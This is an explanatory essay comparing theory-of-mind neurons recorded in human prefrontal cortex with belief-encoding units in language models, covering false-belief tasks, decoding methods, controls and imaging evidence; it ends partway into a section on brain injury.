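# Belief-encoding units in language models compared with theory-of-mind neurons in the human prefrontal cortex

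## The false-belief task and the two kinds of unit compared

Theory of mind is the capacity to ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to other people and to oneself. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone uses this capacity when they see a woman search through her purse and conclude that she thinks her phone is in there. Brain imaging had already tied theory of mind to a network of regions when Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded single neurons in the frontal lobe of awake surgical patients. They found some that fired at different rates depending on whether a character in a story believed something true or something false. Two members of that team and a colleague then looked for the same thing inside language models, the programs behind chatbots. Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023),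 in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, reported that some of the numbers inside the larger models also differ between the two kinds of story, and described a "striking resemblance" to the neurons. The claim is that brains and language models both contain units (neurons in one case, numbers in the other) that respond to whether another's belief is true or false.

The claim matters because a correct answer alone doesn't show that a model represents what a character thinks. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and a model could answer a question about a mistaken character by reusing the wording of similar stories. Evidence about the model's internal workings might help to rule this out. If a model sorted beliefs in something like the way the brain does, that would be some reason to take seriously the idea that it has the concept of belief, though how strong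 a reason depends on exactly what the experiments compared.

### Tom and the jar

You and Tom see a jar on the table. Tom leaves, and you move the jar to the cupboard. Where does Tom think the jar is?

The right answer is the table. Anyone who says "the cupboard" has gone by where the object is and ignored where Tom thinks it is. This is a false-belief story. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task for children in 1983, and the reason for making the belief false comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) recounts his argument that a child who correctly predicts where a person will look for an object may just be going by where the object is. A prediction based on the person's belief differs from one based on the object's location only when the belief is false.

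Young children get the false-belief task wrong in a consistent way. Zaitchik-Samet showed thirty preschoolers puppet skits in which Big Bird secretly moves his cookies while Cookie Monster watches television. When she asked where Cookie Monster thought the cookies were, the youngest group (a little over three on average) answered correctly 20% of the time, the four-year-olds 80%, and the group close to five every time. Every wrong answer gave the cookies' real location. The percentages are rough because each group had only ten children, but studies in many countries have found the same shift, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers claim that infants already understand false beliefs, but this is disputed.

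Researchers studying neurons or models need pairs of stories that differ as little as possible, so that a difference in activity has few possible causes. In the true-belief version that Jamali and colleagues used with their patients, Tom leaves and you open the jar but don't move it. In another version, you move the jar while Tom watches through the window. Zaitchik-Samet devised the false-photograph control, in which a photograph takes Tom's place. You photograph the jar on the table, then move it to the cupboard, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

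| Story | Where the jar is now | Where Tom thinks it is, or where the picture shows it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Cupboard | Table |
| True belief, jar left in place | Table | Table |
| True belief, Tom watches the move | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| False photograph | Cupboard | Table |
| True photograph, jar left in place | Table | Table |

Tom believes the jar is on the table both in the false-belief story and in its partner, where the jar stays in place. The question and answer are also the same. A unit that responds differently to these two stories therefore can't be doing so because of where Tom thinks the jar is. It might be responding to the mismatch between his belief and the facts, or merely to the jar having moved. The version with the window helps rule out the second possibility, because the jar moves whether or not Tom sees it. His belief changes, and so does whether it is true.

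The photograph stories test whether a unit responds to any mismatch between an old state of affairs and a new one, even when no mind is involved. Such a unit should separate false photographs from true ones just as well as it separates false beliefs from true ones. False beliefs can also be compared directly with false photographs. Both stories contain an out-of-date record of where the jar is, but only in the belief story is that record in somebody's head. Neuroscientists have used this comparison as a localizer, a pair of contrasting story sets used to find the brain regions that are more active for one set than for the other.

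The false-photograph task may be an imperfect control for the false-belief task. Zaitchik-Samet found that preschoolers had as much trouble with photographs as with beliefs, which suggested that their problem lay with representations in general. But when Perner, Leekam and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, gave matched versions of both tasks to the same three- and four-year-olds, success on one had no substantial correlation with success on the other. A plausible reason is that a photograph of the jar on the table isn't really false, because it correctly shows where the jar was when the photograph was taken, whereas Tom's belief is about where the jar is now, and it is wrong. A sign that misdirects people would be a closer match, since it also represents the present. Some later story sets include both kinds of control under one label. The "photograph" controls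 in *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) include a story about an old bus timetable still in circulation after the times have changed, which is more like a sign than a photograph. So a unit that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs may be responding to minds, or to false representations of the present.

### Spikes, selective units and decoding

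Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A fine electrode close to a cell can detect each spike, and the cell's activity is usually measured by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second over a chosen period. Jamali and colleagues counted spikes for 1,000 milliseconds, starting 200 milliseconds after the question began because prefrontal neurons take a moment to respond. Brain imaging is much coarser. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021), it captures many thousands of neurons at once, combining neighbouring cells that do quite different things into one signal.

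Suppose a neuron fires at 6, 4, 5 and 3 spikes per second on four false-belief trials, and at 2, 3, 1 and 4 on four true-belief trials. The averages are 4.5 and 2.5. If a difference like this holds up over many trials, the neuron is a selective unit.

Decoding tests how well a researcher can guess, from the firing rate on a single trial, which kind of story the patient heard. A simple rule is to guess "false belief" when the rate is above 3.5 spikes per second and "true belief" when it is below. This rule gets six of the eight trials right, or 75%, while blind guessing would get 50% on average.

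A score of 75% is weak evidence when there are only eight trials. There are 70 ways to assign four "false" and four "true" labels to these eight firing rates, and the same rule scores 75% or better on 17 of them. So a neuron whose firing is unrelated to beliefs would do this well about a quarter of the time. The score is also biased upward if the researcher picked 3.5 after looking at the trials the rule has to classify. Jamali and colleagues guarded against both problems. They fitted their rule on 80% of the trials and scored it on the remaining 20%, repeated this 200 times with different random splits, and compared the result with the scores they got after shuffling the labels.

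The same method extends to many neurons. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are their firing rates on one trial, the decoder computes a weighted sum,

*s* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

and guesses "false belief" when *s* is above a threshold θ. The 2021 team used a Fisher discriminant, which chooses the weights so that the two kinds of trial lie far apart relative to the scatter within each kind.

Selectivity and decoding are related, but a selective neuron may be of little use for decoding. With enough trials, even a tiny difference in average firing becomes statistically reliable, although it barely helps to classify a single trial. When neuroscientists write that a neuron "predicts" a false belief, they mean that a researcher can predict the type of trial from a record of its spikes. This doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses the difference, and the same is true of units in language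 models.

### One number inside a language model

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training. At this point, the list for "jar" contains no information about Tom or any other part of the story.

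That changes as the list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's list, and the result is the token's hidden state after that layer. Two kinds of component make these additions.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds in information from them in proportion to the weights. In "Tom leaves, and you move the jar; he thinks it is on the table", one head might put most of its weight on "Tom" when it processes "he", while another links "it" to "jar". Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat". Its list may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

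The neurons inside a layer work on one token at a time. In outline, each of them computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, puts the result through a simple function that often leaves it at or near zero, and adds its output back into the hidden state with another set of weights. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + what the attention heads add + what the neurons add.

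After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next token. If the text ends with "Tom thinks the jar is on the", a model that handles the story well will give "table" a high probability.

Jamali and colleagues compared a neuron in the brain with a hidden-state dimension, which is a single number in a hidden state. In a toy model whose hidden states have only four numbers, the token "jar" in the question might have the hidden state (0.2, −1.3, 0.7, 0.1) after the tenth layer when the question follows the false-belief story, and (0.2, −1.3, −0.4, 0.1) when it follows the true-belief partner. Only the third number differs. If it differs in the same direction across many pairs of stories, the third dimension of layer ten is a selective unit. Real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers per token in each layer, so they have many candidate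 units.

The model study looked only at hidden states over the words of the question, because the question is identical in both stories of a pair. The two stories also have the same number of words, so any difference in the hidden states at the question must have come from the story through the attention heads. The researchers averaged each dimension over all the question's tokens, which gave one number per trial as the equivalent of a neuron's firing rate. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead use the last token before the model answers.

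The 2023 study calls a hidden-state dimension an "artificial neuron", but people who study language models normally use "neuron" for the components described above, which compute a weighted sum inside a layer.

A brain cell has its own inputs and output, and its firing rate can't fall below zero. A hidden-state dimension can be positive or negative, and is closer to a running total of what the attention heads and neurons in every layer up to that point have added.

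### Encoding a belief, having one, and having the concept

A note with the words "Tom thinks the jar is on the table" encodes Tom's belief without having any beliefs itself. Anyone who reads it can learn what Tom thinks.

To believe something is to take it to be true and be ready to act on it. The youngest children in Zaitchik-Samet's study had beliefs about the cookies, since all of them could point to where the cookies really were, but most couldn't say where Cookie Monster thought they were. On the usual reading, these children did not yet have a full concept of belief.

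Having the concept of belief means being able to think of a state as something that can be false, that anyone can hold, including oneself, and that guides what its holder does. Zaitchik-Samet describes experiments in which young children see a closed candy box, say that it contains candy, and then find a pencil inside. Many then say that another child who sees the closed box will think it contains a pencil. In a variation, children claim that they had thought all along that it contained a pencil. They make the same mistake about their own past belief as about someone else's, which is what one would expect if they lacked a general idea of false belief.

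A failed test is weak evidence that the concept is missing, though. In another of Zaitchik-Samet's experiments, the three-year-olds succeeded when they were told in advance that a character would lie, and were told where the object really was instead of seeing it. In the standard task, seeing the object seems to have interfered with their answers. Passing is also weak evidence that the concept is present, because a child or a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut that has little to do with beliefs.

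Selective units are most relevant to whether a model encodes beliefs, but they don't by themselves show that it does. In the model study, Jamali and colleagues interpreted the difference between true- and false-belief trials as suggesting an "ability to represent another's perspective". But a unit could show that difference by responding to whether the jar moved. Even if it does encode whether Tom's belief is true or false, the model might carry that information much as the note on the fridge does, without the concept of belief that the five-year-old has. To conclude that the model has the concept, one would want to see it use the same internal states for other people's beliefs and for its own (if it has any), and to see those states shape its predictions about what the believer will do.

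## Recordings from single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people because it requires putting electrodes into the brain. Deep brain stimulation is one of the few operations that allow it. Surgeons implant a wire that sends electrical pulses to a target deep in the brain, often to relieve a movement disorder. At Massachusetts General Hospital, they find the target by lowering fine electrodes and recording from cells along the way. Jamali and colleagues also recorded near the surface, in the superior frontal gyrus, a long ridge at the top of the frontal lobe. During these recordings, the patients were awake and answered questions about stories they heard, and the operation then continued as planned. In 2023 the team corrected its estimate of the exact recording sites, which were somewhat further back and to the side.

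### Patients, cells and stories

Eleven patients did the main task. Seven had essential tremor, three had Parkinson's disease and one had dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. They were aged 32 to 73, with an average of 62. The team excluded anyone whose scores on standard cognitive tests were far from the average for their age. Four more patients did additional control tasks.

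The surgeons moved five tungsten electrodes forward in tiny steps until they picked up neurons, then held them still for four or five minutes to check that the signal was steady. They didn't search for neurons that responded to the stories. If they had, the share of selective cells would mean little. One electrode often picks up several neurons, so the researchers sorted the spikes by the shape of their voltage traces. They also required at least 99% of each neuron's spikes to be two milliseconds or more apart, since a neuron needs a short pause between spikes. They recorded 212 neurons over 17 sessions in the main task, about twelve per session, and another 112 in the four control patients.

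A computer played each story, which lasted just under eight seconds, and then a question of about two seconds. Each patient heard roughly 144 combinations of story and question. Some stories were about where an object was, like the one about Tom and the jar, and others were about what an object was. In one of the second kind, you put an apple in a shoebox while Sallie isn't watching, and the question is what she expects to find in the box.

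The team also varied which question followed a story. After the one about Tom, a patient might hear "Where does Tom believe the jar is?" or "Where do you think the jar is?", which made it hard for patients to settle on an answer in advance. People couldn't reliably guess the answers from the questions alone. When 14 healthy volunteers heard only the questions and chose between two answers, they were right 52.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The patients, who had heard the stories, got about 80% right and did equally well on false-belief and true-belief trials.

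The cells fired fewer than two spikes per second on average, so a cell often produced at most two spikes in the one-second window of the main analysis. A single trial from one cell is therefore weak evidence. The researchers counted a cell as selective if the Fisher discriminant's accuracy on held-out trials was higher than 97.5% of its accuracies with shuffled labels.

### Questions about beliefs, and beliefs that are false

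Forty-two of the 212 neurons fired differently when the question was about someone's belief than when it was about a physical record, such as a photograph of the jar. A decoder that combined all 42 identified the kind of question on 83% of trials. This comparison is fairly loose because "Where does Tom think the jar is?" and "Where is the jar in the picture?" also differ in wording, and a neuron could be responding to hearing "think" or "picture". The count also depended on the statistical test, and rose to 62 or 64 with two standard alternatives.

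The comparison between false and true beliefs is stricter because the question is the same in both. In this comparison, 49 neurons were selective, and their combined activity identified the kind of story on 78% of trials. About five of the 212 neurons (2.5%) would pass the threshold by chance, so chance can't account for most of the 49. The alternative tests gave similar counts of 47 and 45. In both stories, you do something to the jar while Tom is out of the room: you move it in one and open it in the other. So the neurons weren't simply responding to Tom's absence or to his having missed something.

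The one-second window closed before the average question ended, so a patient asked "Where does Tom think the jar is?" might not yet have heard "jar". The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the spikes aligned to the word that made the question answerable, and the decoder was right on 77% of trials. When they aligned the spikes to the end of the question instead, it was right on 74%, so the result doesn't depend on the exact timing of the window.

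### What the controls rule out

The photograph stories test whether the cells respond to any outdated record. The researchers trained a decoder on the belief stories and applied it, without retraining, to the photograph stories, where its accuracy was at chance (50%). The cells are therefore unlikely to carry a general signal for outdated records, though they could still respond to any false representation of the present, such as a misleading sign.

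The photograph result also counts against the idea that the cells merely responded to the jar having moved, since the jar also moves in the false-photograph story. A more direct test is the version in which Tom watches through the window, which made up a fifth of the trials about other people's beliefs. The 49 cells separated this version from the false-belief story with 77% accuracy, almost exactly as well as they separated the standard pair. The correlation between individual cells' accuracy on the standard stories and on the window stories was only 0.3, so the finding is more secure for the group than for any particular cell.

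The signal might also reflect effort, since false beliefs may be harder to think about. As a test, the four control patients heard stories that required reasoning about one person's belief about another's belief. In one, Tom and Mary see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, Mary moves the jar to the cupboard, and Tom comes back. The question is where Mary thinks Tom will look for it. Such questions need an extra step of reasoning, so a signal that reflected effort should change. Across 32 cells, decoding was about as accurate as for simple false beliefs, and the average firing rates for the two types of story were 1.49 and 1.47 spikes per second.

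With only 32 cells, a small effect could easily be missed, but other results support the same conclusion. In the main task, the patients answered equally accurately whether the belief was false or true, and they took about the same time to start speaking (1.13 and 1.03 seconds). Firing had no clear relation to the number of characters in a story, the number of objects to remember or the story's length. Leaving out the few stories in which the patient had to infer where things were made no real difference either. In one of these, you and Ned leave a car in the street and a bicycle in the garage, and you switch them while he sleeps.

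The same four patients also heard stories about themselves. In one, the patient sees a jar on a table, and after they leave the kitchen, it falls on the floor. The patient is then asked where they will expect to find it. Because nobody can hold a belief they know is false, the patient has to imagine being mistaken. Thirty-one of the 112 neurons distinguished these imagined false beliefs from true ones. But a decoder trained to read other people's beliefs from the neurons selective for them was right only 49% of the time on the patients' own beliefs.

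So the cells' response to a false belief seems to depend on who holds it. This is evidence against the possibility that patients worked out what Tom thought by imagining themselves in his place, and that the cells registered the imagined mistake. In that case, the decoder should have worked when patients imagined making a mistake themselves. The cells therefore differ from mirror neurons, which respond similarly when someone performs an action and when they see another person perform it. The result also bears on whether the cells could support a general concept of belief, which would have to include one's own beliefs.

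### Separate cells or mixed signals

Jamali and colleagues stress how little the groups of cells overlap. Of the 49 cells that distinguished false from true beliefs, only 11 also distinguished false from true photographs. This could suggest that this part of the brain has separate sets of cells for other people's beliefs, physical facts and oneself. In Askham's *Single neurons may power key ‘theory of mind’ skills* (2021), the neuroscientist Michael Platt, who took no part in the study, calls the information in the cells "very, very specific" to understanding another person's perspective.

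Whether 11 is a small number depends on how many cells one would expect by chance. The recordings contained almost as many cells selective for photographs (46) as for beliefs (49), so some would be selective for both even if the two had nothing to do with each other. The paper doesn't give the expected number, but simple arithmetic on its counts does. Forty-six of 212 cells is 21.7%. If selectivity for beliefs had no bearing on selectivity for photographs, 21.7% of the 49 belief-selective cells should also have been selective for photographs:

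49 × 46 / 212 = 10.6.

The team found 11. The same calculation for other people's beliefs and the patient's own gives 30 × 31 / 112 = 8.3, and the team found 10.

| Compared with | Cells recorded | Selective for others' beliefs | Selective for the comparison | Both, if independent | Both, as found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 212 | 49 | 46 | 10.6 | 11 |
| The patient's own beliefs | 112 | 30 | 31 | 8.3 | 10 |

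Of the cells that distinguished false beliefs from true ones, 22% were also selective for photographs, compared with 21% of the other cells. Knowing whether a cell was selective for beliefs would therefore barely help you predict whether it was selective for photographs.

The overlap of 11 cells is about what one would expect from a single population in which each kind of information is distributed independently of the others. If belief cells were a separate class, the overlap should have been close to zero, though statistical flukes might have put one or two cells in both groups. If the cells signalled any mismatch between past and present, most of the 49 should have been in both groups.

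The paper's own tests of the overlap are compatible with this. They gave P-values of 0.36 for photographs and 0.14 for the patient's own beliefs, and the paper describes the groups as largely distinct. But if the codes were independent, the probabilities of an even larger overlap than the one found would be 0.36 and 0.15. The tests therefore seem to have checked whether cells shared two codes more often than chance, and found no significant excess. If belief cells were a separate class, cells would share the two codes less often than chance.

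The decoder can fail completely on photographs even though more than a fifth of its cells distinguish them. Suppose two cells both fire more for false beliefs, so the decoder adds their firing rates. If one cell fires more for false photographs and the other fires less, the changes cancel out in the sum, and the decoder does no better than guessing even though each cell distinguishes the photographs. The 50% therefore shows that the weights that work for beliefs don't work for photographs, which is a finding about how the population is organised. It doesn't show that these cells carry no information about photographs. Platt's word "specific" fairly describes the pattern across the cells, but it fits the individual cells less well.

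Single neurons that respond to combinations of different things have what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, a term they first used for neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, point out that a neuron may look selective for one thing just because the experimenter tested too few others. On this view, some of the 38 cells that distinguished beliefs but not photographs may also respond to things that the 2021 team never varied. The McGovern Institute's press account, *Individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans identified* (2021), is consistent with this, describing some of the neurons as specialized but adding that others may "multitask". Mixing isn't universal, though. Vaccari and colleagues also describe recordings from a paralysed patient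 in which separate groups of cells represented different body parts, with other information mixed together within each group.

The overlap counts can't rule out a mild version of the separate-class view. Chance alone would make the overlap with photographs vary by two or three cells in either direction, so a slight tendency for belief cells not to respond to photographs could go unnoticed. Cells that fire a lot are also easier to decode and so more likely to pass both tests, which could hide such a tendency. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* describes a better test, which uses how strongly each cell responds instead of a yes-or-no count. Each neuron gets two weights, one for each kind of information, which together define a direction. The directions spread evenly between 0° and 90° if the codes are mixed at random, and cluster near 0° and 90°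 if each cell carries only one code.

### What Tom believes

A signal that someone's belief is true or false doesn't specify what the person believes. If you know only that the jar is in the cupboard and that Tom is wrong about where it is, he could think it is on the table, on a shelf or in the fridge. If the story mentions only the cupboard and the table, you can infer that he thinks it is on the table. So even if the patients used this signal to answer, the cells need not represent Tom's belief that the jar is on the table.

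It is also uncertain whether the cells signal that Tom's belief is false or that it differs from the patient's. The patients know where the jar is, so Tom's belief is false exactly when it differs from theirs. Distinguishing the two would require stories in which the patient doesn't know where the jar is or is mistaken about it.

Jamali and colleagues did look for more specific information by dividing the belief stories into those about where something was and those about what it was. Sixty per cent of the 49 cells distinguished false from true beliefs about what a thing was, and 34% did so for beliefs about where it was, such as Tom's belief about the jar. As a group, the cells that passed each test had accuracies of 81% and 84%. Dividing the stories leaves fewer trials for each test, so some cells probably failed for lack of data. But at most about a third of the cells can have passed both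 tests, which is weak evidence that single cells signal false belief in general.

The researchers then sorted the things that characters had in mind into six groups: common objects, containers, foods, places, animals and appearances, such as being red. They could tell the right group from the rest using the cells' activity with 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The groups are too coarse to separate a table from a chair, though they do separate a table from a cupboard, which is a container. The analysis also can't show that the cells connect the table with Tom, because "table" is the answer the patient is about to give, and a patient who has just heard a question about a photograph of the jar may have the same word in mind.

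The team also tested how often the cells' activity correctly indicated all four features of a trial: whether the question was about a belief, whether that belief was false, whether it concerned a location or an identity, and which of the six groups was involved. It did so on 36% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected by chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625). The team reasonably concludes that the population carries a good deal of information about each story. But the first two features don't specify what the character believes. Evidence about the belief's content has to come from the other two, and of those, the 64% result comes closest to identifying what Tom thinks.

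### Wrong answers

The patients got about a fifth of the questions wrong, so the researchers could test whether the cells' activity was related to the answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the decoder distinguished false-belief from true-belief stories 72% of the time when the patient answered correctly and 56% of the time when the patient didn't. For all four features together, accuracy fell from 37% to 13%. The cells' average firing rate was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a lapse in the patient's attention hadn't simply reduced their firing.

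This is the study's best evidence that the signal is connected with understanding the story, but how they are connected is less clear. A patient who answers "the cupboard" in the false-belief story has treated Tom's belief as true. If the cells followed the patient's own judgement about Tom, they should then fire as they do for true beliefs. The decoder would classify the story as a true-belief story, and its accuracy on wrong answers would fall below 50%. It fell only to 56%, which is closer to what we would expect if the signal was weak when patients went wrong, perhaps because they had misheard or forgotten part of the story. A mixture of different errors could also give this figure.

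Ziv Williams, who led the study, made a stronger claim than the numbers support when he told Askham that one can "almost predict" whether a participant will get the answer right before they give it. Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that you predict a right answer whenever the decoder has identified the story correctly and a wrong one otherwise. You would be correct for 72% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones, or 58% overall, which is only a little better than the 50% you would get by flipping a coin. A method that also used how clear the signal was on each trial might do better.

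### Pooled cells and few patients

The accuracies for groups of cells, including the 78% for false and true beliefs, come from artificial trials, so they don't describe activity in any one patient's brain. The team built these trials because it recorded only about twelve cells per session. For example, it combined one cell's spikes from a false-belief trial with another cell's spikes from a different false-belief trial, often in a different patient, until every cell was included. It repeated this random matching 200 times. The team calls the result a lower bound because the method ignores correlations between neurons that a decoder might have used.

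Correlations can also make decoding worse. Neurons in the same brain share some of their random fluctuations, for instance when alertness rises and falls. If two cells both fire more for false beliefs, and both also fire more on the same random occasions, adding the second cell doesn't improve decoding much, because its errors coincide with the first cell's. Combining spikes from different trials artificially removes these shared fluctuations. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* explains that shared fluctuations can reduce the information in a population when they push the cells in the same direction as the signal does, and can increase it when they don't.

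A recent experiment suggests that the effect often makes decoding worse, but only slightly. In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded many prefrontal neurons at once in two monkeys that were remembering a location. They compared the real trials with artificial ones made by shuffling each neuron's trials. Decoding was significantly worse with the real trials in seven of 13 sessions, better in one, and no different in five. So the 78% isn't a guaranteed minimum, though the figure for cells recorded together may not be far off.

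The way the team chose the cells may also have raised the figure. It selected the 49 cells because they distinguished false from true beliefs, then measured how well those same cells did so together. It tested the decoder on trials that it hadn't used to fit the weights, but it seems to have used those trials also when choosing the cells. Cells that were selected partly by luck would then look better than they are. It's hard to tell from the paper how large this effect is, but it is unlikely to explain most of the result, since only about five such cells would be expected by chance.

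Another limitation is that the main task included only eleven patients, all with a movement disorder and most of them fairly old. Removing any one of them barely changed the accuracy of the pooled decoder, and patients with Parkinson's disease had similar scores and firing rates to those with essential tremor. One unusual patient is therefore unlikely to have produced the findings. But recordings made during this kind of surgery can't show whether healthy people have such cells in the same proportions.

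Finally, the researchers only observed the cells. They didn't stimulate or silence them while the patients were answering, so the patients might have answered just as well without these cells. Another part of the brain could have worked out what Tom thinks and passed the result on. When Askham asked the psychologist Uta Frith about the study, she found it "pretty amazing" but wanted to know where the cells get their input and when in development this begins.

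## What brain imaging and brain injury say about the recorded cells

In 2023, two years after the original paper, Jamali and colleagues placed their recording sites on a standard three-dimensional map of the brain and found that their first estimates had been slightly off. The sites lay further back and further to the side, and covered a somewhat wider area. They spanned the superior frontal gyrus and reached its border with the middle frontal gyrus. The correction changes how well the cells' locations match what brain imaging has found, but it doesn't affect the decoding results, which depend only on how the cells fired.

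Imaging studies of theory of mind generally find activity in front of the corrected sites, so the team concluded that its cells probably came from near or outside the regions active in those studies. It also suggested that those regions may be specialised for inferring what others think, while the recorded cells may be more closely tied to how well people perform theory-of-mind tasks. The evidence is that decoding was more accurate when the patients answered correctly. But many other signals would also be stronger on correct trials, such as one that helps people follow the story or hold back the obvious wrong answer.

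### Cells that imaging could miss

Functional MRI, which most of these studies used, combines the activity of neighbouring neurons, so a region can look inactive even when individual cells in it carry information. Suppose a patch of cortex contains 100 neurons. When Tom's belief about the jar is false rather than true, ten of them fire two more spikes per second, ten fire two fewer, and the other 80 don't change. The patch's total firing is the same in both cases, but a decoder could distinguish them by giving the two groups of ten opposite weights. The team's discovery of selective cells is therefore compatible with imaging usually showing little in the same area.

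The location matters more for what to call the cells. A location in the middle of a region that many imaging studies link to theory of mind would have been independent evidence that they belong to a system for thinking about minds. After the correction, almost all the evidence for this comes from how they fire. All 212 cells also came from one stretch of cortex, so it's unclear whether other parts of the brain contain fewer cells like them. It is safer to describe them as neurons whose firing differs between false-belief and true-belief stories than to call them "theory-of-mind neurons", which suggests that they are specialised for representing minds.

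### Representing a belief and registering a disagreement

When you hear that Tom left before you moved the jar, you can work out that he thinks it is still on the table, which means representing his belief. You also register that his belief conflicts with your own. A true-belief story has no such conflict, so a brain region or neuron that responds only to conflict would distinguish true-belief from false-belief stories without representing what Tom thinks.

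In *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) pooled earlier imaging studies to try to separate activity for representing beliefs from activity for disagreement. For representing beliefs, they used 34 experiments, with 769 participants, that compared stories about beliefs with stories about physical or perceptual facts. For disagreement, they used 17 experiments, with 323 participants, that compared false beliefs with true ones.

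The two comparisons showed activity in different places in the middle of the frontal lobe. When beliefs were compared with physical facts, activity peaked 54 and 56 millimetres in front of a fixed landmark near the centre of the brain. When false beliefs were compared with true ones, there were six peaks, between 8 and 36 millimetres in front of the landmark. The two areas overlapped only in a few tiny spots, the largest 32 cubic millimetres.

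The correction is interesting because the recorded cells lie farther back in the brain than most theory-of-mind activity, just as activity for disagreement lies farther back than activity for representing beliefs. The studies that Jamali and colleagues cite in the correction fit the same pattern. Two of the four that found activity near the recordings were about reasoning with true and false beliefs, and two of the four that found it farther away were general reviews of theory of mind. The match between the recording sites and activity for disagreement is only rough, because the imaging peaks for disagreement are close to the midline and the correction moved the recording sites away from it.

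The left and right temporo-parietal junctions, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet towards the back of the brain, both responded more to beliefs than to physical facts. The left one also responded more to false beliefs than to true ones. The two responses overlapped much more there than in the frontal lobe. If any region both represents beliefs and registers disagreements about them, the left temporo-parietal junction is a better candidate than the cortex the 2021 team recorded from.

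Arioli and colleagues acknowledge that none of the comparisons completely isolates the representation of a belief. Participants can ignore Tom altogether in a true-belief story, but in a false-belief story they have to consider him and his belief also conflicts with reality.

| Stories compared | Representing what a character believes | Disagreement between character and participant |
|---|---|---|
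| True belief and a physical fact | Perhaps in the first | In neither |
| False belief and false photograph | In the first only | In the first only |
| False belief and true belief | In the first, perhaps in both | In the first only |

The 2021 decoder failed on false photographs, but the recorded cells could still have been signalling that Tom and the patient disagreed. An old photograph of the jar conflicts with where the jar is now, without anyone in the story disagreeing with the patient. Arioli and colleagues note that there is no evidence that this kind of conflict is an adequate control for conflict between two people.

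In the 2021 results, the decoder also failed when patients imagined being mistaken themselves. If the cells signalled any conflict between a belief and the facts the patient knew, the decoder should have worked there too. The cells could still be signalling conflict, but only disagreement with another person.

Experimenters can make participants represent the belief in both true-belief and false-belief stories. Arioli and colleagues describe an experiment that gave people three statements in random order, about what a character believed, what the character wanted and where the object really was. On at least half of the true-belief trials, participants learned the belief before the facts, so they couldn't just substitute their own knowledge. If neurons still distinguished false from true beliefs on such trials, the difference couldn't be due to patients ignoring the character whenever the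 belief was true, but it could still be due to disagreement between the belief and the facts.

### What else the medial frontal cortex does

Özdem, Brass and colleagues (2019) propose in *The neural representation of mental beliefs held by two agents* that the posterior medial frontal cortex detects a conflict between what you know and what someone else believes, and that regions at the sides of the frontal lobes then help you suppress your own answer. They place the conflict detector 20 millimetres in front of the landmark, almost exactly at one of the peaks in the meta-analysis. This kind of conflict detection isn't specific to beliefs. Arioli and colleagues found that part of the same area was also active when people performed one action while watching someone else perform another.

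Other experiments suggest that the region does more than detect conflict. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, scanned 28 people while windows opened in a screen to show clouds of red and blue dots. A character behind the screen could see through only some windows. Participants then said whether they had seen more red or more blue dots, and what the character would say. Their two answers differed on 36.7% of trials. Activity low in the medial frontal cortex followed the dots as they really were, whichever question people were answering. Activity higher up adjusted to whether the question required the participant's private evidence or only the evidence that both had seen.

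The finding fits better with a region that helps select the right evidence for the person you're thinking about than with a simple disagreement detector, which wouldn't need to do this. People weren't perfect at it, since the dots that only they had seen still slightly influenced their predictions about the other character.

Whether true or false beliefs produce the stronger response also varies. In Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, 15 people watched films in which a ball rolled behind a screen and a character left either before or after its last move. Nobody asked them about the character's beliefs. The right temporo-parietal junction responded most when the character wrongly believed that the ball was behind the screen. The medial prefrontal cortex, at a point well forward of the recorded cells, responded most when the participant and the character both believed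 that it was there. This is weak evidence, because the study had so few participants and the medial prefrontal result only just reached significance. But it is a reason not to assume that a difference between true and false beliefs always means the brain is working harder on the false ones.

The forward part of the medial prefrontal cortex isn't clearly specialised for beliefs either. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes an experiment in which this area responded just as much to stories about a person's appearance or bodily sensations as to stories about their thoughts. Even if the recorded cells had come from the centre of the region identified by imaging, their location alone wouldn't have shown that they were involved in processing beliefs.

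### Damage to the medial frontal lobe

Brain injuries can help show whether people need a region to understand others' beliefs, which imaging and recording can't do. If people still understand others' beliefs after losing the region, it isn't necessary, at least in adults.

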